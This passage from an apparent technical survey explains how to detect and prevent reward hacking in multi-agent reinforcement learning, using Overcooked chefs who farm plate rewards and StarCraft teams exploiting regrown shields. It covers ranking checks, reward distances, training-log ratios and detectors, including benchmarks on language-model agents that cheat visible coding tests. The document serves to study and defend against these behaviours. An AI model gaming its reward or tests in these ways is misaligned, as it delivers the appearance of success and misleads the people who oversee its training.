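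Information missing from the recorded state causes false alarms as well as misses. If the state leaves out how many plates remain on the stack, the search may report a loop as endless when it would stop once the plates run out.

For a team, each state must include every agent. Suppose the designers stop rewarding a chef for picking up a plate that the same chef put down. Two chefs can still earn 6 points every four steps by passing one plate back and forth over a counter, but a graph of one chef's moves doesn't contain this loop.

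### Ranking whole episodes

A designer who cannot search the whole graph can still write down a few episodes and calculate the return for each. If people agree that one episode is better than another, the reward should give the better one a higher return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes this comparison as one of eight sanity checks.

Without training an agent, researchers checked published rewards for self-driving cars by comparing the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Nine of the rewards were described in enough detail to score both episodes, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return, probably because the car collects points for progress before it crashes.

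For a kitchen team, the list should include a clear success and several plausible failures, such as episodes where both chefs are busy but deliver nothing. The table shows the scores for five episodes of 200 timesteps under three versions of the reward. The first version gives the usual points for each step, the second rewards taking a plate only while a soup is cooking, and the third turns the step rewards into a potential that returns to zero at the end of the episode.

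| What the team does | Soups delivered | Usual points | Plate rule | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chefs cook and deliver | 6 | 222 | 222 | 120 |
| One chef delivers, the other stands still | 4 | 148 | 148 | 80 |
| Both chefs put nine soups on plates and leave them on the counter | 0 | 153 | 153 | 0 |
| Both chefs farm plates with the three-step loop | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Both chefs stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

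Under the usual point values, repeatedly collecting points for plates scores more than the best episode. The plate rule prevents this, but the nine undelivered soups still score more than the four soups that one chef delivers alone.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

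coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and the human judge put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the human's judgment. If the human judges by deliveries alone, the usual points give P = 4, Q = 3, X = 0 and Y = 3, so the coefficient is 0.12. The plate rule raises the coefficient to 0.63, and the potential-based version has a coefficient of 1.

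Agents don't always learn the wrong behaviour when a reward ranks episodes in the wrong order. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a bad episode and changing it only enough to remove the fault. If the bad version still earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Serving one of the nine soups would add 20 points, so a team that has got that far has an incentive to start delivering. The plate farmers' loophole is real, because switching to cooking for half the episode would lose them 200 points and earn about 148 for four soups.

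When agents train on different rewards, designers have to repeat the ranking for each agent. If they checked only the team's total reward, they would miss conflicts like the one under the mixed reward, where chef A earned more by not passing onions.

A reward can also rank sure outcomes correctly and still encourage bad gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. That order is right, but a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, more than the parked car. Knox and colleagues calculate the success probability p at which the gamble and the safe choice are equally good. Here 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is 5/6, and the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues'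 estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the hunger task. The rewards were ones that Booth's participants had written, or rescaled versions of them. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20% if they had not. These averages come from groups of only six and five people. Even the practitioners who saw the coefficient adjusted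 their weights 44 times on average.

The result depends on which episodes the designers think of. Muslimani and colleagues recommend episodes with clearly different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the hunger task, coefficients from 12 such episodes correlated closely with those from 1,200. A list for the StarCraft task would need an episode in which the team spares its enemies and waits for their shields to recharge, but designers who had thought of that might already have changed the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking by hand for all unwanted incentives as impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

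### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the designers can state the true reward as a formula, they can compare it with the dense reward on individual transitions, without writing out episodes. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling all rewards or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that is unaffected by either change.

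EPIC first adjusts the reward for every transition from a state s to a state s′:

adjusted reward = R(s, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, over possible actions and next states, and M is the average of m over all states. The full definition also lets R depend on the action. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

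Suppose a chef is empty-handed, holding a plate or holding a soup. The true reward is 20 for delivering a soup, which takes the chef from holding a soup to being empty-handed. We set γ to 1 and weight all nine transitions equally, including those in which nothing changes. If the designers add a potential of 3 for holding a plate, an empty-handed chef who picks one up gets 3 extra points. The extra reward averages 1 over transitions from the empty-handed state and −2 over those from the plate state, and M is 0. The adjusted extra reward for picking up the plate is therefore 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other transition.

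| Dense reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| 20 per delivery, plus a potential of 3 for holding a plate | 0 |
| 20 per delivery, plus 3 for every plate taken | 0.07 |
| 20 per delivery, plus 20 for every plate taken | 0.38 |
| 3 for every plate taken, nothing for deliveries | 0.71 |
| −20 per delivery | 1 |

The second reward is the one that chefs can farm, yet its distance is only 0.07. The calculation leaves out how quickly the chefs can deliver, so the distance is the same whether or not farming is worthwhile. If a chef can always fill a plate in one step, a delivery takes three steps and earns 23 points, or about 7.7 per step, compared with 1.5 per step for repeatedly taking a plate and putting it back. If filling a plate works only once in 20 tries, a delivery takes 22 steps on average and earns about 1.05 points per step, so farming is better.

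Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the true reward and another reward limits how much true return the designers can lose by optimising the other one. The limit is at least 16/(1 − γ) × the distance × the size of the true reward. With γ at 0.99 and a distance of 0.07, the limit is more than 100 times the size of the true reward, which is too loose to rule out farming.

Later distances, such as DARD from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), take the rules of the environment into account. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also proves that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured against the range of returns that policies can achieve. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random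 environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

In larger environments, designers have to estimate these distances from samples, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, where the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The three estimates were in the right order, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 could have rejected a harmless reward.

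The choice of sample can also hide a serious flaw. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on transitions from an agent that moved at random, and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert that walked straight to the goal. Only a mixture of the two behaviours reached the remote spot often enough to reveal the problem, with a distance of 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A sample can miss the problem of regrown shields in StarCraft in a similar way.

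All these distances compare the dense reward with a true reward, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks. Overcooked has one in deliveries, and StarCraft has one in wins. But where cooperation is optional in Overcooked, agents trained on a dense reward that matches deliveries perfectly could still leave one chef idle.

Skalse and colleagues leave multi-agent tasks to future work. A distance of zero between two rewards would be less reassuring in those tasks, because agents that learn separately may reach different equilibria under equivalent rewards, as they did in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment.

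## Detecting divergence during training and in evaluation

Flaws that designers miss before training can still show up in the training log if it separates the team's results from its dense reward. Agents usually train on a sum, r + λfᵢ, which can rise because the team delivers more soups (r) or because it collects more shaping reward (fᵢ). Designers should therefore plot r and fᵢ separately, and record fᵢ before multiplying it by λ. If they record λfᵢ instead, chefs who farm plates at a constant rate will seem to farm half as many once λ has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

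The table shows an invented training run in the constructed kitchen, where every plate pick-up earns 3 points. The figures are team averages per 200-step episode, with λ = 1.

| Checkpoint | Soups delivered | Onions placed | Plates taken | Finished soups picked up | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 191 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 245 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 60 | 3 | 285 |

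A researcher who saw only the return would keep the team from checkpoint 4, which delivers fewer soups than the teams from checkpoints 2 and 3.

A rising return with flat success can be harmless. Early in training, chefs may learn to fill pots long before they deliver anything, and the dense reward is meant to teach such intermediate steps. A team that already wins every battle can't improve its win rate, so any further rise in its return must come from other behavior, which may or may not be harmless. Falling success with a rising return is much stronger evidence of a flaw in the reward.

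Small declines are hard to detect because measured success rates are noisy. The StarCraft team's win rate fell so far that a handful of test battles would have revealed it. But if a team's true win rate slips from 95% to 90%, and the designers run 32 test battles at each checkpoint, the standard error of the measured difference is 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point decline itself. With 320 battles per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the decline starts to be distinguishable from noise.

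### Counting paid steps per completed goal

Designers can also divide the number of times the team performs a rewarded step by the number of times it reaches the goal. One delivered soup needs three onions and one plate, so a competent team's ratios should be a little above 3 and 1. In the invented run, plates per delivered soup go from 1.5 to 1.2, then to 4.8 and 20. The ratio rises to 4.8 while deliveries are still steady at five, so it gives an earlier warning than the delivery count. Onions per delivered soup stay between 3.2 and 3.5 throughout, which shows that the plate step is the one at fault.

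The denominator should count completions of the final goal, which here are deliveries. Chefs who plate nine soups and leave them on the counter have a perfect ratio of one plate per plated soup, even though they deliver nothing. Their ratio of plates to deliveries is undefined, so the log should also show the counts. It is also better to divide totals over many episodes than to average per-episode ratios, because a single episode without a delivery would make that average undefined.

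A ratio can be high even when the team is playing well. For example, a chef may put a plate down to free its hands for an onion, or to let a partner use the plate. Designers therefore need to measure the normal range on a team they know plays well. For StarCraft, a suitable ratio is the damage dealt divided by the enemies' total starting health and shields, because farming regrown shields pushes it above 1.

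The count of completed goals should also separate valid completions from invalid ones, as Urgun and Gungor do for deliveries. In Coordination Ring, the team with only the sparse reward averaged 0.15 valid deliveries and 11.30 invalid ones, while the team with the best dense reward averaged 7.65 valid and 0.85 invalid. Counting all deliveries together would have made the failing team look better than the successful one, with 11.45 deliveries to 8.50. The failing team had no dense reward to farm, so its invalid deliveries are a sign of poor play, but the same miscount could hide farming in a team that did have one.

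### Comparing a team with one the designers trust

When designers can't measure the true result often enough to plot it, they can check whether a newly trained policy has begun to behave differently from one they trust. Pan and colleagues, who found that true reward can drop suddenly as agents become more capable, proposed Polynomaly, a test for detectors that make this check. Each detector receives a trusted policy of moderate quality and a second policy from the traffic or pandemic setting, and must classify the second as aberrant or not. It should flag policies when the true reward starts to drop, while raising few false alarms about harmless ones.

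False alarms are likely because a policy's behavior also changes when it improves. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards, and the true reward dropped under only five of them. In the Atari game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks steered better, shot less often and survived longer, which also raised their score. A detector that compared how often the agents fired could have reported this improvement as a fault.

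The comparison can also miss faults if it covers only the agents' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from blood sugar management, where the proxy reward penalised the cost of insulin. One policy chose doses only slightly lower than the trusted policy's in each situation, but over time these small differences moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels would have revealed a large difference that a comparison of doses would mostly have missed.

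The network that Laidlaw and colleagues train to distinguish the two policies estimates

d(s, a) = log( how often the new policy takes action a in state s / how often the trusted policy does )

Besides calculating a penalty from d, designers could inspect the steps where it is highest. In the earlier example, the farming StarCraft team faces a Zealot with a regrown shield 5,000 times as often as the trusted team, so d at those steps is log 5,000, or about 8.5. A person still has to watch those steps and decide whether the new behaviour is clever or harmful.

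As in the search for loops, each state must include every agent. Suppose each chef in both the trusted team and the new one spends half its time at the pot. The trusted chefs take turns there, but the new chefs arrive and leave together. A detector that examines each chef's position separately will find no difference between the teams.

### How reliable detectors have been

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a test of automatic detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments. A combination of six detectors had an F1 score above 75% in every setting the researchers tried. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases the detectors catch. A score of 75% could mean that one alarm in four is false and that the detectors miss one real case in four.

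These accuracy figures come from a minority of the episodes, because expert labels were too expensive for the other 13,091. The researchers counted an unlabeled episode as reward hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Only one or two detectors flagged another 18.3% of the unlabeled episodes. The researchers found that many of these were subtle or emerging forms of hacking, so the three-vote rule probably misses some real cases. Requiring only one vote would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

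Detectors for language-model agents usually read a transcript of the agent's work. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets and measures how well ordinary language models can find reward hacking in them. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hacking transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The models scored between 0.817 and 0.962, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The four strongest were less accurate on two datasets, MALT and TRACE, which *RH-Detect* takes as a sign that agents using tools over many turns are harder to monitor. Teams of agents are likely to work this way too.

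Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when few teams farm the proxy reward. Suppose 20 of 1,000 saved teams farm it, and the detector flags 95% of those teams and 5% of the others. It will flag 19 farming teams and 49 others, so only about 28% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if a person can check each alarm in a minute by watching an episode, but not if every alarm stops an expensive training run.

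Another check is to test agents on cases they have not seen. If a coding agent cheats on the visible tests, its program should fail hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that some programs written without cheating also failed the hidden tests because they didn't generalise, while others passed even though the agent had not genuinely solved the problem. The equivalent for a kitchen team is a layout it did not train in. Chefs that farm the proxy reward should deliver few soups there, but so may honest chefs that learned only one layout.

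Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty if they know in advance what a cheating agent would do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to plant known loopholes in an environment so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent has used them. In a kitchen, designers could add a return shelf and count how often chefs take back a plate they have just put there. The count would measure how readily a training method leads to farming, and the correctly labelled episodes could be used to test other detectors. This method can't reveal a loophole that nobody has thought of.

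### Three measures of how a team works

None of these methods shows whether agents work together. Urgun and Gungor calculate three more measures from recorded episodes. Two use only the shaping rewards, because the sparse reward is the same for every agent.

Payoff imbalance describes how unequally the agents collect shaping reward. Let Sᵢ be agent i's discounted total of shaping rewards over an episode. For n agents,

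payoff imbalance = (sum of |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| over all pairs) / ((n − 1) × sum of all |Sᵢ|)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The result is 0 if all agents collect the same amount and 1 if a single agent collects everything.

Incentive alignment is the correlation between two agents' shaping rewards across time steps, averaged over all pairs of agents. Urgun and Gungor interpret values near 1 as a sign that the agents' rewards reinforce each other's behaviour, and values near zero or below as a sign of separate or conflicting incentives.

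The table applies both measures, without discounting, to four pairs of chefs. Each chef earns the usual points for their own steps. The cooking pairs come from the example in which chef A can either cook separately or pass onions to chef B. The farming pairs use the three-step plate loop.

| What the chefs do | Soups delivered | Payoff imbalance | Incentive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook separately | 6 | 0 | about −0.08 |
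| A passes onions, B does the rest | 8 | 1 | undefined |
| Farm plates at the same moments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Farm plates, one chef a step behind | 0 | about 0 | about −0.5 |

The pair that delivers the most soups has the worst possible payoff imbalance, because B performs every action that earns shaping reward. The pair's alignment is undefined because A's shaping reward is always zero, and correlation with a constant is undefined. Two chefs who farm plates in unison get perfect values on both measures. If one of them starts a timestep later, alignment drops from 1 to about −0.5, although their behaviour is otherwise the same. Chefs who cook separately get an alignment slightly below zero only because they rarely earn shaping reward in the same timestep.

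Payoff imbalance also becomes less sensitive as the team grows. If one agent collects nothing and the others collect equal amounts, the imbalance is 0.5 in a team of three but only 0.11 in a team of ten. With potential-based shaping, each agent's total depends only on the potential at the start, so the measure can't show which agents did the work.

The third measure, action coupling, is the normalised mutual information between two agents' actions, again averaged over all pairs:

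action coupling = I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) / √(H(Aᵢ) · H(Aⱼ))

H(Aᵢ) is the entropy of agent i's actions, which measures how unpredictable they are. I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. The measure is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if each action determines the other.

Agents jammed in a corridor are also strongly coupled. Suppose two chefs stand still, blocking each other, for half an episode, then choose independently and evenly among the other five actions for the rest. Each chef's actions have an entropy of 2.16 bits. Knowing whether one chef is standing still reveals whether the other is, which provides 1 bit of information, so the coupling is 1/2.16, or 0.46. Two chefs who repeatedly step aside in the same direction to let each other pass would have a coupling of 1.

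Action coupling can also be low for a team that cooperates well, because it compares only actions taken in the same step. A chef may pick up an onion ten steps after its partner left it on the counter. In short recordings, chance raises the score slightly. Two chefs who press the six buttons at random would score about 0.03 on average in a single 200-step episode.

Urgun and Gungor found that in later rounds of reward design, coupling rose in all four kitchens. Alignment rose in three kitchens, and payoff imbalance fell in Forced Coordination, where both chefs have to contribute. Deliveries rose along with these changes. But the averages include only rewards whose teams reached a minimum sparse return, so they don't show what values the measures would take for a team that farms the dense reward. Urgun and Gungor call them descriptive summaries.

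### Replacing a partner

Designers can measure an agent's contribution more directly by replacing it with one that does nothing. They can then compare the full team's deliveries with those of each agent beside an idle partner. The table shows this comparison for the same two chefs, including the case in which A stands still anyway. The last column is the full team's deliveries minus the sum of the two results with an idle partner.

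| What the team has learned | Full team | A replaced | B replaced | Gain from playing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cooks, A stands still | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cook separately | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A passes onions, B does the rest | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Replacing A makes no difference in the first team, which shows that A is a free rider. In the second team, both chefs contribute, but neither helps the other. Only the third team delivers more than its members would separately. The comparison must use deliveries rather than the shaped return, because otherwise two chefs who handle plates just to collect shaping rewards would look like a productive team.

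An idle chef can block its teammate, especially in a narrow loop such as Coordination Ring, so designers should place it out of the way or remove it. In Forced Coordination, every team's score drops to zero when one chef is idle because the layout requires both, so the drop doesn't show what the team has learned. The gain from a second chef can also be negative for a good team if the kitchen has too few pots to keep both chefs busy.

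Pairing an agent with an unfamiliar partner tests whether it can cooperate with anyone other than the partners it trained with. Biswas and colleagues scripted a chef that places onions on the central counter in Counter Circuit and leaves the rest to its partner. They paired this chef with four agents that earlier researchers had trained to play with strangers, and also had 36 people play with the same agents. An offer is ignored when the partner puts an object within the agent's reach and the agent does not use it.

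| Agent | Points with a copy of itself | Points with the scripted chef | Points with people | Scripted chef's offers ignored | People's offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 36 | 76 | 89% | 70% |
| MEP | 100 | 43 | 50 | 76% | 82% |
| HSP | 120 | 0 | 41 | 100% | 81% |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 23 | 100% | 98% |

All four agents scored far lower with the scripted chef than with a copy of themselves. COLE completed only 0.6 useful hand-overs per episode with the scripted chef, whereas two chefs both following the script's plan would have completed about 4.4. The two agents that scored 120 with their copies had very different scores with the scripted chef, so a good training result did not reliably predict performance with a new partner.

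A drop in points does not by itself show that an agent refuses to cooperate. One chef can do every step in Counter Circuit, so an agent that merely ignored the offered onions could still have delivered soups. HSP and FCP delivered none, which suggests that the scripted chef also disrupted their usual play, perhaps by getting in their way. The share of offers an agent ignores is a more specific sign of refusal, but it also depends on the task. In Forced Coordination, where agents need their partners, they ignored only 37% to 41% of people's offers.

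Biswas and colleagues also trained agents with an extra reward for useful hand-overs. The number of hand-overs rose, but the points from deliveries stayed about the same. Once a measure is part of the reward, it becomes a proxy and can no longer serve as an independent check. Their definition of a useful hand-over excludes objects that go back and forth, which blocks the most obvious way to collect the reward without helping the team. This exclusion matters because most hand-overs may be useless even without such a reward. When HSP played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, only 1.82 of about 14 hand-overs per episode were useful.

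### Whether agents depend on each other

Statistical measures can test for dependence over time as well as in a single step. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures to check ALEM, a survival game they built to test coordination. Teams of agents gather materials, make tools, trade and fight monsters. Some targets require several agents to act on the same step, while others require a hand-over within a limited time. Each agent has a role, such as miner or warrior, and is less reliable at tasks outside it.

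The researchers recorded agents that had learned by reinforcement learning in simpler versions of the game and in the full game on its easy setting. Higher values mean stronger dependence:

| Kind of dependence | Several agents, no roles or joint tasks | With roles | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a teammate helps predict an agent's action | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agents coordinate on the same step | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
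| Agents coordinate across different steps | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

All three measures rose as the game required more teamwork. But two of them were already above 0.3 in a version with no joint tasks, perhaps because agents in the same world react to the same events. So designers can't treat a value of 0.3 as evidence of useful teamwork unless they know what the same agents would score in a comparable task that doesn't require teamwork. Tessera and colleagues point out that higher values indicate stronger dependence but don't imply better results.

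An experiment can test whether a behavior causes better coordination or only correlates with it. Tessera and colleagues prevented language-model agents from sending messages on the hardest setting and found that the agents' joint work depended on communication. Gemini-3.1-Pro-High's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, while its score for ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. For the smaller model Gemma-4-31B, coordination fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and the score for ordinary tasks rose slightly.

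### Scoring solo and joint achievements separately

These results are visible because ALEM keeps two scores. The base score covers achievements such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, worth up to 217 points. The coordination score covers joint achievements, worth up to 159. Each achievement counts only once per episode, even if several agents reach it, so a team can't raise its score by repeating one.

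Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models in teams of three copies, and trained other teams in the game itself for comparison. The table gives some results from the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum in each category:

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-High | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4-High | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
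| Trained in the game, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained in the game, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4-High had a higher total than the much smaller Gemma-4-26B-A4B, but less than half of Gemma's coordination score. Someone who saw only the totals would pick the wrong model for a job that depends on teamwork. In principle, a team could reach 58% of the total without a single joint achievement.

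The language models had not trained on ALEM's reward, so GPT-5.4-High's low coordination score is not reward hacking, but it does show that a combined score can hide weak coordination. GPT-5.4-High made the most trades of any model, averaging 48.9 across all difficulty settings, compared with 29.3 for Gemini-3.1-Pro-High, so its low score doesn't mean that it avoided its teammates. Counting friendly acts such as trades would have suggested that it coordinated well.

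The last two rows show why separate scores are useful during training. Between 100 million and 1 billion steps, the best base score rose by only 1.4 percentage points, while the best coordination score rose by 12. Each row gives the best results from four algorithms at that training length, so the two rows may come from different algorithms. A designer who watched only the base score might have stopped training before the agents learned most of their teamwork.

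Combined scores also hide the effect of changing partners. Tessera and colleagues built six teams from different models and compared each team with the average result of the same models when each played with copies of itself. In the mixed teams, coordination fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while the base score rose by an average of 1.1. The total changed by less than one point in five of the six teams. Each team had only 10 to 20 runs, so the individual differences are uncertain, but coordination fell in all six.

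GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and their developers have since released newer models. Tessera and colleagues did not test any Claude models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models coordinate.

By contrast, the Overcooked score in *VS-Bench* combines points for preparing a soup with points for delivering it, for a total of 20 per soup. Two chefs can deliver at most two soups in the 50 time steps allowed, for 40 points. The benchmark rescales the points so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.1 and o3 scored 15.6, which might mean they sometimes delivered a soup.

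The unscaled results suggest that neither model delivered a soup. The two models averaged 7.0 and 6.4 points per episode, well below the 20 points for one complete soup. Their standard deviations over ten episodes were 2.2 and 1.2, and a single delivery in any of those episodes would have made the standard deviation larger. Both scores must therefore come entirely from intermediate steps. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

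## Fading out dense rewards and choosing them by the team's real results

Designers who record deliveries or wins separately from the dense reward can also use these results to improve training. One common method is to fade out the dense reward during training, so that only the team's real results count at the end. Another is to try many dense rewards and keep the one whose team gets the best real results.

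### Reducing the weight to zero

The usual schedule lowers the weight λ on the shaping reward in a straight line:

λ(t) = max(0, 1 − t/H)

Here t is the number of time steps trained so far, and H is the step at which the shaping reward disappears. For example, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) trains Overcooked agents for 60 million steps and sets H to 60 million. The table applies this schedule to the constructed kitchen with the three-step plate loop and shows the team's points per 200-step episode.

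| Steps trained | λ | Deliver nine soups | Deliver one soup | Farm plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 333 | 37 | 400 |
| 15 million | 0.75 | 295 | 33 | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.5 | 257 | 29 | 200 |
| 57 million | 0.05 | 188 | 21 | 20 |
| 60 million | 0 | 180 | 20 | 0 |

The schedule removes the incentive to farm much later for a weak team than for a strong one. A team that can deliver nine soups earns more by cooking than by farming plates once λ falls below about 0.73, after 16 million steps. A team that can deliver only one soup doesn't reach that point until λ falls to about 0.05, which leaves it 3 million steps in which cooking is the better choice.

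If H equals the whole training period, the team never trains on the delivery reward alone. A shorter H, like the one Carroll and colleagues used, can leave time for that. But if the team hasn't learned to deliver by the time the dense reward is gone, it has only a sparse reward that it rarely receives.

Some designers don't fade the dense reward out completely. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* lowers λ from 1 to 0 over all of training in most kitchens, but only to 0.5 in Distant Tomato. In the constructed kitchen, the skilled team would no longer gain from the three-step loop at a final weight of 0.5, but the two-step loop would still earn 300 points, compared with 257 for nine soups.

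The effect of the weight also depends on the size of the sparse reward. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), each chef receives half of its own shaping reward and half of the 20 points for a delivery, which leaves the balance between them unchanged. In the earlier example of the mixed reward, chef A would still do better by not helping, since it would earn 85.5 points by cooking separately and 80 by passing onions.

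### Habits that outlast the reward

Setting λ to zero changes the reward the team receives from then on, but it does not reverse what the team has learned. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) give a single agent a bonus for actions common in its own best episodes and fade the bonus linearly to zero. They note that the fading does not undo earlier updates or turn the agent into one that trained without the bonus.

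This persistence is useful when the habits are good. Chefs who learned to fill pots while onions earned points will keep filling them, which leaves them close to a delivery. But chefs who learned only to farm the plate reward now earn nothing from anything they do, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one action above another, as with an untrained team.

The farming team may be worse off than an untrained one, because it explores less. An untrained chef picks among six actions at random, so it takes any two particular actions in a row once in 36 attempts on average. If a trained chef follows its plate habit 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other five actions, it takes two particular actions outside the habit only once in 250,000 attempts. Many algorithms include a small bonus for random behaviour, which would gradually weaken the habit, but the chefs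 would then go back to pressing buttons at random without having learned to cook.

Fading can still help an agent that has some chance of reaching the goal. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) describes simulations in which a single agent given misleading shaping got stuck without fading but reached the goal with it. The shaping for an action in a given state was divided by the square root of the number of times the agent had tried it, so it faded with experience rather than training time. Under such a rule, a plate worth 3 points at first would be worth 0.3 after 100 pick-ups and 0.03 after 10,000, so an agent that farmed plates would earn less and less. Counting visits is hard, however, in a kitchen with millions of states.

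### Training with and without shaping

*CooT* compares agents that had a fading dense reward with agents that had only the sparse one, under two existing methods for training an agent to cooperate with strangers. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) trains the agent with partners chosen to behave unpredictably and differently from one another. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) uses partners with their own hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up plates. The agents with the dense reward trained for 10 million steps, with λ reaching zero at the end. The table shows each group's average points from soups when playing with unfamiliar partners.

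| Kitchen | MEP, sparse only | MEP, shaped | HSP, sparse only | HSP, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 41.1 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.6 | 16.6 | −1.9 | 29.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 | 127.4 | 130.9 | 134.0 |

(Wrong recipes lose points in the second kitchen, so a score can be negative.) Shaping made the largest difference in Coordination Ring, where the chefs constantly get in each other's way. It made almost no difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef has a mostly self-contained workspace and the sparse reward alone was enough. This matches the first section, where sparse rewards failed mainly in kitchens where a first delivery was unlikely.

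The results come from three training runs per method, and some vary widely. HSP without shaping averaged 41.8 in Bothway Coordination with a standard deviation of 37. The comparison shows that useful skills learned through shaping can last after it ends. But no agents kept the full dense reward to the end of training, so we can't tell whether fading it out prevented any farming.

CooT's own agent used no dense reward directly, and it did better than both shaped methods in three of the five kitchens. But it learned by imitating recordings of agents that other researchers had trained, so its results don't show that a team can learn to cook without shaping.

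### Letting match results set the weights

A fixed schedule fades the reward whether or not the team is ready, while population-based training adjusts it according to results. Many agents train at the same time, and copies of the successful ones replace the unsuccessful ones, with small random changes to their settings, which can include the shaping weights.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to seize each other's flags. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own weights for those events. Agents learned from their weighted points within games, while a slower process selected agents by whether their teams won. A comparison agent that trained only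 on winning learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned weights levelled off below strong human players. The population surpassed strong human players, but it also had a more elaborate neural network, so the choice of rewards doesn't explain all of its advantage over the comparison agents.

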